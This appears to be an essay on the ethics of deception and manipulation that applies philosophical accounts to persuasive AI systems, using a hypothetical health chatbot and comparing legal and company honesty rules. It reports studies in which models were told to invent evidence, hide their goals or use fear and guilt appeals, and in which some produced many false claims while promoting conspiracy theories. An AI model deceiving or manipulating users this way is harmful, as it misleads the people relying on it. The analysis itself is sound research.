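Persuaders are likely to make this kind of mistake. Breakey points out that people tend to overestimate their own rationality and the accuracy of their beliefs, so they will too readily conclude that misleading others is justified. If they follow a rule against lying, they don't have to judge whether each lie is justified. The rule can include an exception for immediate threats to life, because someone facing a murderer doesn't need to weigh the consequences so finely. The participants in Jensen and colleagues' experiments who preferred unconditional honesty seem to have valued it partly for this reason.

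The usual objection is that a rule chosen for its good results has no authority when breaking it would clearly produce better ones. A consequentialist can reply that such cases are rarer than they seem to the person who wants to lie. Even so, a consequentialist can fault a kind lie that nobody will ever discover only for breaking a useful rule, whereas on the autonomy view the lie wrongs the person who believes it.

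### Leaving out a misleading fact

In Breakey's main example, Anna tries to persuade Bob of her strong pro-choice position on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make him hesitate, but she leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him. Everything she says is true, her reasoning is sound, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Unlike someone who palters, Anna wants Bob to end up with a true belief, and he may do so.

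Breakey argues that Anna still wrongs Bob in three ways. Bob has not consented to a discussion in which she filters the evidence. She replaces his judgement of what is relevant with her own. And if he acts on the belief she has given him, his choice is less fully his own. His belief is also fragile, because he may abandon it, and stop trusting Anna, when he comes across the missing facts.

Speakers still don't have to mention everything. Anna does nothing wrong by concentrating on her best points when time is short, or by leaving out facts she knows Bob already has. A lawyer or salesperson also does nothing wrong by presenting one side of the case when listeners expect that. Doctors are harder to classify, because a patient may expect them to leave out discredited worries but may also expect to hear anything that could affect his consent.

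Breakey allows that rational manipulation might be justified in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, much like the lie to the murderer. In other cases, the case against Anna is fairly strong, but it may not show that honesty is insufficient. According to Breakey, persuaders usually present themselves as giving a complete case. If Bob believes that Anna has done so, she has left him with a false belief about their conversation, and someone could say that this is what wrongs him. In a better counterexample, the speaker would hide nothing.

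### A guilt trip under three accounts of manipulation

*Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) gives an example of manipulation that need not involve deception. A mother dislikes a trivial decision her daughter has made about her own life, so she reminds her daughter how hard it was to raise her and asks, "How can you do this to me?" The hardship may have been real, and the daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing, but such appeals tend to work on her anyway.

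Philosophers usually define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. The accounts give different verdicts on the mother:

| Account | What makes influence manipulative | Verdict on the guilt trip |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict) | It works without the person deliberating | Not manipulation, because the daughter thinks about what to do |
| Bypassing reason (hidden influence) | The person is unaware of it | Not manipulation, because she sees through it |
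| Trickery | It produces a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state | Manipulation, because her guilt is out of proportion |
| Pressure | It makes refusal costly, but not so costly as to be coercion | Manipulation, because refusing means feeling guilty and upsetting her mother |

Most people would call this manipulation, which counts against both versions of the first account. Broadening that account to cover all non-rational influence would wrongly count dressing smartly for an interview as manipulation. An account based on trickery also misses cases such as nagging a parent for a new phone, and one based on pressure misses Iago's deception of Othello.

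Some philosophers therefore count influence as manipulation if it uses either trickery or pressure. Robert Noggle tries to unite the two by defining manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. When pressure succeeds, the person's mistake is to act against their better judgement. That describes the daughter well if she thinks she should stick to her decision and then gives in.

Radim Bělohrad defends the link between manipulation and deception by arguing that manipulators always hide their intentions, and that influence that is open but irresistible is coercion rather than manipulation. Cohen replies that people are not usually to blame for what others coerce them to do. If open seduction were coercion, an adulterer could escape blame by proving that someone had openly seduced him.

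A rule against deception would therefore not forbid the guilt trip, though it could still wrong the daughter. If she were planning something seriously immoral, guilt might be appropriate, and her mother might do nothing wrong by appealing to it. But her decision is trivial and none of her mother's business, so the appeal burdens her without giving her a good reason.

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right. On her view, critics of the mother would have to identify a right that the mother infringed, which isn't easy. But even a mild wrong would show that a truthful argument can still wrong someone.

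### When good reasons are disrespectful

The guilt trip persuades for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the daughter's decision. A persuader who gives only true and relevant reasons might seem safe from criticism. Cholbi (2016) notes that John Stuart Mill contrasted compulsion with reasoning and persuading, both of which he thought permissible.

George Tsai challenges this view in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). In his example, which McKenna quotes, Claire is deciding between law school and graduate study in philosophy, and her father Peter bombards her with arguments for law school. Tsai argues that giving reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust in someone's ability to recognise or weigh them. It can insult the person and intrude on a decision they should have the chance to think through first. Claire may feel that the choice is less her own,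 even if Peter's arguments are good.

Philosophers have replied in several ways:

- Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. This may protect the ideal, but few real conversations between parents and children would meet it.
- Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, accepts that such persuasion can be wrong, but thinks this is because it goes against the person's will. If so, Peter could presumably avoid the wrong by waiting until Claire asked for his opinion.
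- Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that it can also be paternalistic to hold back. Someone who doesn't bother to offer moral reasons, because they doubt that the other person can engage with them, shows the same distrust.

Galley's point usefully limits Tsai's. Peter would be no more respectful if he kept quiet because he thought Claire couldn't follow an argument. Respecting her seems to mean leaving her room to decide, which depends on his timing and persistence as well as his motives.

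In *Paternalistic persuasion*, Fleisje (2023) makes a similar distinction using video recordings from a Norwegian hospital. A doctor convinces a patient if her reasons lead him to want the treatment, and persuades him, in Fleisje's narrower sense, if he agrees while still preferring something else. One cancer patient changed her mind after a doctor explained ways to avoid the severe numbness she feared from a drug. Fleisje doesn't consider this paternalistic.

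Another patient, who needed a kidney stone operation, wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded the needle used for a spinal block. The doctor asked about his fears, but kept arguing for the spinal block until the patient hesitantly agreed. Fleisje thinks the doctor's reasons were medically sound, but that she was paternalistic because she overrode his preference and he might end up with treatment he didn't want. Fleisje adds that such paternalism can sometimes be justified.

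McKenna concludes from cases like Claire's that it can be rational to change your mind in response to an argument even though the other person was wrong to press it on you. A strategy that reliably leads people to well-supported beliefs may therefore still be unethical. McKenna suspects that some defenders of nudges, which steer choices by changing how options are presented, show that it is reasonable to respond to a nudge and then assume that there is nothing wrong with nudging.

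Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, also argue that rational persuasion can be pro tanto wrong, and that online platforms make this more likely. A reply, *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, blames the setting. It gives a hypothetical example in which two camps use factual and scientific arguments to support opposite advice about diet. Someone who can't judge which case is stronger may follow whichever they hear first, with lasting effects on their health. The example shows that good reasons can seriously mislead someone without anyone lying, although it is less clear that either camp has wronged them.

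### From what people judge to what is right

Most participants in Rosero and colleagues' study thought of ways to justify the robot's lie to Maria, but majority opinion doesn't make the lie right or wrong. Inferring that the lie is permissible because people approve of it assumes that their approval is a reliable guide, and that assumption would need its own defence.

Verdicts can still show what people expect of one another, which can change what a persuader owes them. If car buyers expect sellers to mention only a car's good points, a seller who does so misleads fewer of them. Verdicts also help predict which practices people will accept. A hospital that allowed kind lies might lose its patients' trust whether or not the lies were wrong.

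Cohen and Zultan defend a more ambitious use of experiments. They agree that questionnaires cannot settle a moral dispute. Instead, they look for factual assumptions behind a moral theory and test those. Their argument about trust has four steps:

1. Betraying someone's justified trust is wrong, and betraying greater trust is worse.
2. One reason for thinking that lying is worse than misleading is that people place more trust in explicit statements.
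3. In the Deceiving Game, investors did not place more trust in explicit statements.
4. So the experiment undermines this reason for thinking that lying is worse.

The obvious objection is that facts about how people behave can't show how they ought to behave. Cohen and Zultan reply that their argument starts from a moral premise, which they assume rather than derive from their results. They compare it to the principle that greater harm is worse. People can accept that principle without an experiment, but they may well need one to find out which of two acts hurts people more.

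The messages depended heavily on what consultants had seen, and investors acted on them. This is also evidence against the idea that players saw deception as part of the game. If players had felt no moral restraint, consultants would have sent whichever message earned them more, and investors would have learned nothing from it.

This defence answers the charge of deriving values from facts, but it establishes less than Cohen and Zultan suggest. The size of an investment shows how much someone relies on a message, which may differ from how badly a lie would betray them. If the two always matched, a politician whom nobody believed would do almost nothing wrong by lying. A Kantian can also say that lying is worse because of what the speaker does to the hearer's reasoning, however much the hearer trusts the speaker. Cohen and Zultan consider the similar claim that lying is inherently more deceptive.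 They reply that what matters morally is how effectively each method deceives people, but this is a moral claim that the game can't test.

They acknowledge that experiments cannot show how much weight a moral reason deserves, and that their results might differ in other cultures.

The same method can test parts of the other arguments. The consequentialist case for honesty assumes that well-meant lies damage trust in the liar's word, and the ratings of prosocial liars support this. The autonomy argument assumes that people have not agreed to the lies others tell them. Levine's findings suggest that many would accept a lie that spared them pointless pain, so the argument is weaker against such lies than against lies that influence a decision. But no survey could establish the autonomy argument's fifth premise, that it is wrong to use a person merely as a means.

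## Whether persuasive systems should be held to honesty norms

Designers of persuasive systems have to act without waiting for philosophers to agree on when it is wrong to deceive someone. Before a health service lets a chatbot talk to patients, somebody has to decide what it may tell a man who is unsure about taking a new tablet. That decision will apply to every patient who asks.

The designers could adopt one of these rules:

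1. A ban on falsehoods: the system never asserts anything it has reason to think false.
2. A ban on deception: the system never creates a false belief by any means, including true statements.
3. A benefit-or-consent rule: the system deceives users only where they would benefit or would consent.

Only the two bans are honesty norms, since the benefit-or-consent rule lets good consequences excuse a lie.

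### One patient under three rules

Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks the chatbot whether the tablet will make him dizzy. In trials, 8 in 100 people who took it felt dizzy, compared with 5 in 100 who took a dummy pill. (These numbers are invented.) The tablet would lower his risk of a stroke, so the health service wants him to take it. The chatbot could reply in several ways:

| Reply | Ban on falsehoods | Ban on deception | Benefit-or-consent rule |
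|---|---|---|---|
| "Eight in 100 people felt dizzy, against five in 100 on a dummy pill." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "This tablet doesn't cause dizziness." | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if he would benefit or consent |
| "None of our patients has reported dizziness." (They all started yesterday.) | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if he would benefit or consent |
| "Think how ashamed you'll be if your children have to nurse you after a stroke." | Allowed | Allowed, unless it exaggerates the risk | Allowed, unless it exaggerates the risk |

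The ban on falsehoods is the easiest to apply, because anyone with the trial results can check the reply against them. The words "has reason to think" also cover carelessness. A chatbot that repeats an old leaflet despite having the trial results in its records breaks the rule, and nobody has to settle whether chatbots have beliefs. But the rule allows the claim about patients who started yesterday.

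The ban on deception covers that claim, but nobody could follow it literally. If the man hears "eight in 100" and concludes that he will certainly feel dizzy, an accurate answer has given him a false belief. The rule therefore has to target replies that are meant to create a false belief, or that carelessly create one, and someone has to judge which replies do. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) includes instructions for making such judgements about AI models. They don't count honest mistakes, or harmful advice that conceals nothing, as deception. They count withholding information as deceptive only if there are signs that the model was trying to leave someone with a seriously mistaken idea.

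The benefit-or-consent rule depends on who estimates the benefit. If the man repairs roofs for a living, dizziness could harm him far more than most patients, and the chatbot may have no information about his job. His consent is a safer basis, but acting on it rarely requires a lie. He might tell the chatbot in advance not to mention minor side effects, because reading about them makes him feel them. The chatbot can say that it is leaving them out at his request, which deceives nobody. If he later asks directly about dizziness, he has probably changed his mind, so his earlier request is a weak justification for a false answer.

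None of the three rules reliably forbids the appeal to shame. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) describes a similar case, a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells them to be ashamed of ordering a meal. Klenk criticises earlier work on AI risk for not distinguishing manipulation from deception, which leaves designers unsure whether a system that never deceives could still manipulate. It could, so a health service would need a separate rule about pressure.

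### Proposals for persuasive technology

Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander published a set of principles in 1999 that Stock and colleagues call the classical reference on the subject. One principle is that persuasive technology must not misinform people to achieve its ends. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to make an eating disorder less likely. They reject it despite its good purpose, because she may stop trusting persuasive technology altogether if she finds out. They also think people expect some dishonesty from a salesperson but not from a machine, and have no instinct for detecting it in machines.

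Their disclosure principle is weaker. Designers should reveal their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except when this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The health chatbot could therefore hide that it is trying to persuade the man, but could not give him a false figure. Their "golden" principle is that designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. This helps check selfish motives, but it fails when people's circumstances differ. For example, a designer who works at a desk might accept a tablet that a roofer should refuse.

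Stock and colleagues, who ran the trolley experiments on persuasion, suggest that a system should fit its strategy to the moral attitudes of the person it is talking to. For example, a doctor might object to an emotional appeal to live more healthily but welcome new medical evidence. They hope researchers will find links between these attitudes and personality, so that a system can predict which strategies a person will accept.

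They also describe a harder choice, in which a system is meant to persuade someone to take polluting waste to a distant depot but has no convincing argument for the journey. It could lie about a fine, or argue honestly for the less good option of labelling the waste and leaving it at the collection point in the basement. They don't say which is better.

Fitting the strategy to the person seems respectful when the system is choosing between honest reasons, but more troubling when it is choosing whether to lie. Many participants in the second trolley experiment viewed lies favourably, but they were judging lies told to save lives in an emergency. Nobody asked them whether a health service could lie to them about a tablet, so their answers don't give a system permission to do that.

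The profile is also a risk. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, describe how a model could identify highly neurotic people and send them frightening messages. They accept some personalisation. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, may need different reasons for taking a break from work than other people do. But the information that helps a system choose relevant reasons can also reveal the person's weak points.

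In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed that developers should train AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard resembles the ban on falsehoods above. They chose it partly because it is easier to assess than lying, which depends on what the speaker believes and intends. They use "truthful" to mean avoiding false statements and "honest" to mean saying what one believes.

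They also want institutions to test systems before and after release. They worry most that political interests could take over these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. A health service has a smaller version of this problem, because the organisation that decides which claims about the tablet are true also wants people to take it.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

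El-Sayed and colleagues start with the techniques a system uses, rather than whether its statements are true. They define rational persuasion as changing people's minds with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Both can have bad outcomes, but El-Sayed and colleagues think only manipulation harms people through the process itself.

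In their framework, the false claim about dizziness, the misleading claim about the other patients and the appeal to shame could all be process harms. The framework therefore covers more than either ban, because its categories include not just deception but also threats, false urgency, social pressure and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions.

El-Sayed and colleagues give reasons for focusing on the process. Outcomes vary between people. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. Companies' existing policies also mostly target harmful outcomes, such as self-harm. And a developer can examine a model's messages before release, but cannot predict who will be hurt by acting on them.

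These are good practical reasons, but they don't make outcomes less important. A chatbot could give the roofer accurate figures and sound reasons, and he could still fall. The claim that rational persuasion causes no process harm is also disputable, because some philosophers think pressing good reasons on someone can be disrespectful. The two forms also mix in practice, as when a fitness coach described by El-Sayed and colleagues presents scientific evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body.

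### Whether accurate systems persuade less

A strict honesty rule would stop systems from changing people's minds for good reasons if doing so required falsehoods. The largest test so far is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK and studied conversations with AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers used another model to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

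The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the model or its training. Persuasion is the change in people's agreement on a 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Choosing the replies that a second model predicts will persuade best | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
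| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.73 points (not significant) | −2.51 points |

Asking models to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the researchers simply told the model to be persuasive. But it also made some models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with this strategy, compared with 78% with other strategies.

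Inaccurate claims may not be what made the models persuasive, so the trade-off may be less direct than it looks. The most persuasive models made the most claims, and models that make many claims may get more of them wrong. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

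The results allow a rough estimate of what a ban on falsehoods would cost. The researchers estimate that a system designed for maximum persuasion would make 22.1 claims in a conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims. Each extra claim went with an increase in persuasion of about 0.30 points, so removing all the inaccurate ones would cost:

6.6 × 0.30 ≈ 2.0 points

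This is about an eighth of the system's estimated effect of 15.9 points. If the system replaced the false claims with equally relevant true ones, it might be just as persuasive. The estimate assumes that each claim contributes equally and that the correlation is causal, but the study establishes neither.

Later experiments support the first assumption. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changing people's minds.

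People also seemed almost unable to tell which persuaders were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that it had lied or made things up. A persuasive system therefore has little need to lie, but its users will rarely punish it if it does.

### Telling a model to use only true claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested an honesty rule more directly. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a version of GPT-4o that argued either for it or against it. The researchers allowed the model to lie in the first two studies, but told it to use accurate and truthful arguments in the third. They then checked its claims with another AI system.

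| Model | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard version | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard version with truth instruction | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds but did not significantly reduce its ability to argue against them. Most of the theories were false, so in this setting truthfulness mainly weakened persuasion towards false conclusions, which is a point in favour of the rule. If the tablet is good for the patient, the chatbot should be able to make a strong case for it without lying.

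Part of the fall came from the model refusing to play its part. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really try, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If x is the average change in the others, then:

0.852x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55, so x ≈ 7.8 points

The remaining conversations were still about two thirds as effective as those with the standard model. Refusals explain a little under half of the total fall from 11.9 points to 4.6. The rest may be due to the lack of false evidence, but the researchers also told the model to be logically accurate, which could have removed some bad arguments as well as false claims. The studies recruited people separately, so differences between the samples could also explain a small part of the fall.

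Even under the truth instruction, attempts to promote a theory raised belief by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model misled people with true claims, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find little to correct. A ban on falsehoods can therefore make a system much less harmful while encouraging the kind of deception that is hardest to detect.

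A fourth study used four models that were then among the most advanced. The researchers again asked them to promote or oppose theories, and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. When asked to promote theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 40.7% of the time and raised belief by 23.2 points. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each made false claims more than 80% of the time, and raised belief by 20.9 and 16.1 points respectively. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. Among the three models that did promote the theories, those that made more false claims did not raise belief more, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

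### Accurate systems with hidden purposes

A chatbot can also give accurate information while hiding what it wants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot from a campaign that supported a particular policy. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. They then varied what the participants knew:

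- With no label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points.
- With a label saying that the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points.
- With the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal, it rose by 6.3 points.

The label probably made no difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the instructions halved the effect. It also made people see the conversation as more manipulative, the campaign's methods as less acceptable and stronger penalties as more appropriate. The chatbot behaved the same way in every group, so these judgements can't reflect differences in what it was programmed to say. People were objecting to the purpose, the method or the concealment, but participants learned about all three together, so the experiment can't separate them.

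Disclosing an AI's intent to persuade doesn't always make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories just as effectively when they told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds. The AI was also just as effective when they asked it to inform people instead of persuading them. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to avoid evidence and reasoning.

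These participants learned that the AI wanted to persuade them, but not that anyone had told it to hide this. They had also just described a belief that the AI then argued against, so its aim would soon have been obvious anyway. In a political campaign, the disclosure may have made people suspect that the chatbot was giving them only one side. If the health chatbot said "I'm here to help you understand why your doctor recommends this tablet", it might be only slightly less persuasive. Revealing that it had been told to conceal its purpose would probably make it less persuasive still, and a health service shouldn't give that instruction if it would be embarrassed by it.

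### The 2026 evaluation of harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether a model persuades better when it uses manipulative techniques. In one condition, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told it to use techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards instead of talking to the model.

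In conversations about public policy, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers asked it to, and in 8.8% when they did not. The two versions were about equally effective at changing people's minds and behaviour, so an instruction not to deceive apparently did little to reduce the model's persuasiveness in this area.

In the health task, participants chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective but more likely to cause side effects, the other safer but less reliable. The manipulative version of the model was better at getting people to switch supplements than either the cards or the version that researchers had told not to deceive. The version told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. Honest persuasion may therefore be at more of a disadvantage in health than in politics.

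However, the researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, so they can't say which techniques made the difference in health. Appeals to fear and guilt went with smaller changes in belief, while attacks on other groups went with larger ones. These are correlations, and the model might have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

Telling the model not to deceive also didn't make it disclose its goal, and it still argued for one side. A participant who assumed the health assistant was neutral would have had a false belief about it, even if everything it said about the supplements matched the information the researchers had provided.

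### Rules in force

The European Union's AI Act has banned some deceptive AI since February 2025, but its test is narrow. Under Article 5, a regulator has to establish several things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
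3. People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The false claim about dizziness would probably meet the first three conditions if it persuaded the man to take the tablet. But if the tablet was safe for him and prevented a stroke, the claim would not meet the fourth. The same claim could break the ban if the chatbot made it to roofers and some of them were likely to fall. Other laws, such as those on medical consent, might forbid the lie in both cases.

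Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. The Act covers harm to groups, so it might apply to a system that slightly harmed millions of people. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the total harm was significant and that the deception caused it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It doesn't require a chatbot to disclose whom it is trying to persuade or why. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest requiring this disclosure too, modelled on the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisers to name their sponsors.

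AI companies have written broader honesty rules for their own models. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its model Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rules out white lies and false impressions deliberately created with true statements or selective framing. Anthropic describes honesty as close to one of the constitution's absolute limits, though it isn't one. The rule applies to sincere assertions, so Claude can write a one-sided essay or play a dishonest character when a user asks. It can also decline to share information and choose what to emphasise out of compassion.

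OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, also includes a default rule against misleading users. The rule covers making intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. Users can set it aside for purposes such as role-play.

| Rule | Covers false statements | Covers misleading true statements | Requires harm |
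|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | If they are part of a deceptive technique | If they are part of a deceptive technique | Yes, and it must be significant |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No, only disclosure that the system is an AI | No | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, if sincere | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | No |

Under both companies' rules, the health chatbot should not make the false claim about dizziness or the misleading one about the other patients, even if the man would benefit. These rules concern the communication itself, while Article 5 mainly concerns its consequences.

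The rules differ partly because they have different purposes. A government that fines companies needs a high threshold so that it can't punish them for trivial errors, while a company can ask more of its own model. But a company can also change its rules, and its model may not follow them. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 often made false claims when the researchers asked it to promote a theory.

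### Reasons for a stricter norm than people face

People generally judge deceptive humans and machines about equally, so these judgements alone give little reason to hold machines to a stricter norm. The way these systems work gives better reasons to do so.

The number of people a system talks to makes its lies more likely to come out. Suppose each patient has a 0.1% chance of discovering a lie about the tablet. A doctor who tells it once will almost certainly get away with it. If a chatbot tells it to 1,000 patients, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds out is:

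1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a chatbot tells the same lie to 5,000 patients, the chance that at least one finds out can exceed 99%. That patient can tell the others, who will then have reason to doubt the chatbot's advice on other subjects too. So a lie that is worth the risk for one doctor may be a bad policy for a chatbot.

But scale also multiplies the benefits. A kind lie that prevents one stroke for every 10,000 patients prevents 100 among a million. The argument from scale works only when combined with the risk of discovery or error. A single system will make the same mistake with every patient if it has overestimated the tablet's benefits, whereas 1,000 doctors deciding separately whether to lie will make different mistakes, some of which colleagues may notice.

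Repeated contact with a system may protect users by giving them time to learn whether it is reliable, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that this depends on feedback. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the early conversations, the assistant's advice was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

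When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant later persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. In another experiment, participants followed advice from AI assistants 83% of the time and advice from other people 65% of the time.

People often can't judge health advice by its results. If the man takes the tablet and doesn't have a stroke, he can't know whether he would have had one without it. If he feels dizzy, he can't be sure the tablet is the cause. He also can't watch a chatbot's face for signs of lying, and the earlier results suggest that he wouldn't detect false claims from the conversation itself. Rules for developers matter more when users can't protect themselves.

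Honesty may also be easier for machines than for people. A doctor who has to answer an awkward question at once may lie because she can't think of a kind and truthful reply. An AI model can produce several replies in seconds and check them against the evidence before choosing one. In the contest with human persuaders, AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A system with that much material can leave out the false claims and still have enough to make its case.

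### Why a simple rule is not enough

A strict honesty rule would forbid some lies that people tolerate. Most people can think of a justification for the care robot's lie to Maria, the woman with Alzheimer's disease who asks about her dead husband. A robot forbidden to deceive her could still ask about him, or say that she must miss him, without telling her again that he has died. But if that fails and Maria becomes distressed, a complete ban on deception seems cruel.

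Maria's case supports a narrow exception, but not the general benefit-or-consent rule. She can no longer use the truth to make a decision, whereas the man with high blood pressure can. She might also have said, while she was well, how she wanted her carers to answer such questions. Her family and doctors could then authorise the robot to follow her wishes. This exception leaves much less to the judgement of a company that sells robots, because it depends on what Maria wanted and on people who know her.

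Disputed facts create a different problem, because a system can't wait for certainty before it speaks, and a developer may be wrong about which side of a scientific disagreement is right. One solution is to regulate how much confidence the system expresses. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a chatbot that argues against rumours about a recent event. Its instructions list the claims that investigators have refuted, but also mark open questions, such as the attacker's motive, so that the chatbot doesn't sound certain about them. The health chatbot could similarly say that the trials were small and that the true risk of dizziness might be higher or lower than 8 in 100.

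This makes honesty easier to define, but people who disagree about the evidence will also disagree about how much confidence it deserves. Evans and colleagues describe the danger of a political body deciding what counts as true. That danger remains, but it is smaller when the rule covers only clear errors and the system shows its sources so that critics can check them.

The strongest objection to a simple ban on falsehoods is that it still allows a lot of deception through true statements. The experiments on conspiracy theories show that a model can mislead people with mostly accurate claims, and a system with a large store of facts will usually find some that seem to support a false conclusion. A ban on deception covers this, but it is harder to enforce because a regulator has to judge the impression a message gives as well as what it literally says.

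Developers could measure those impressions by asking users what they believe after a conversation. For example, they could ask patients how many people in 100 feel dizzy after taking the tablet. If most patients answer "none", the chatbot has misled them, even if every sentence it wrote was true. The answers would not show whether anyone intended to mislead them, but a developer who sees the results and leaves the chatbot unchanged can no longer call the effect accidental.
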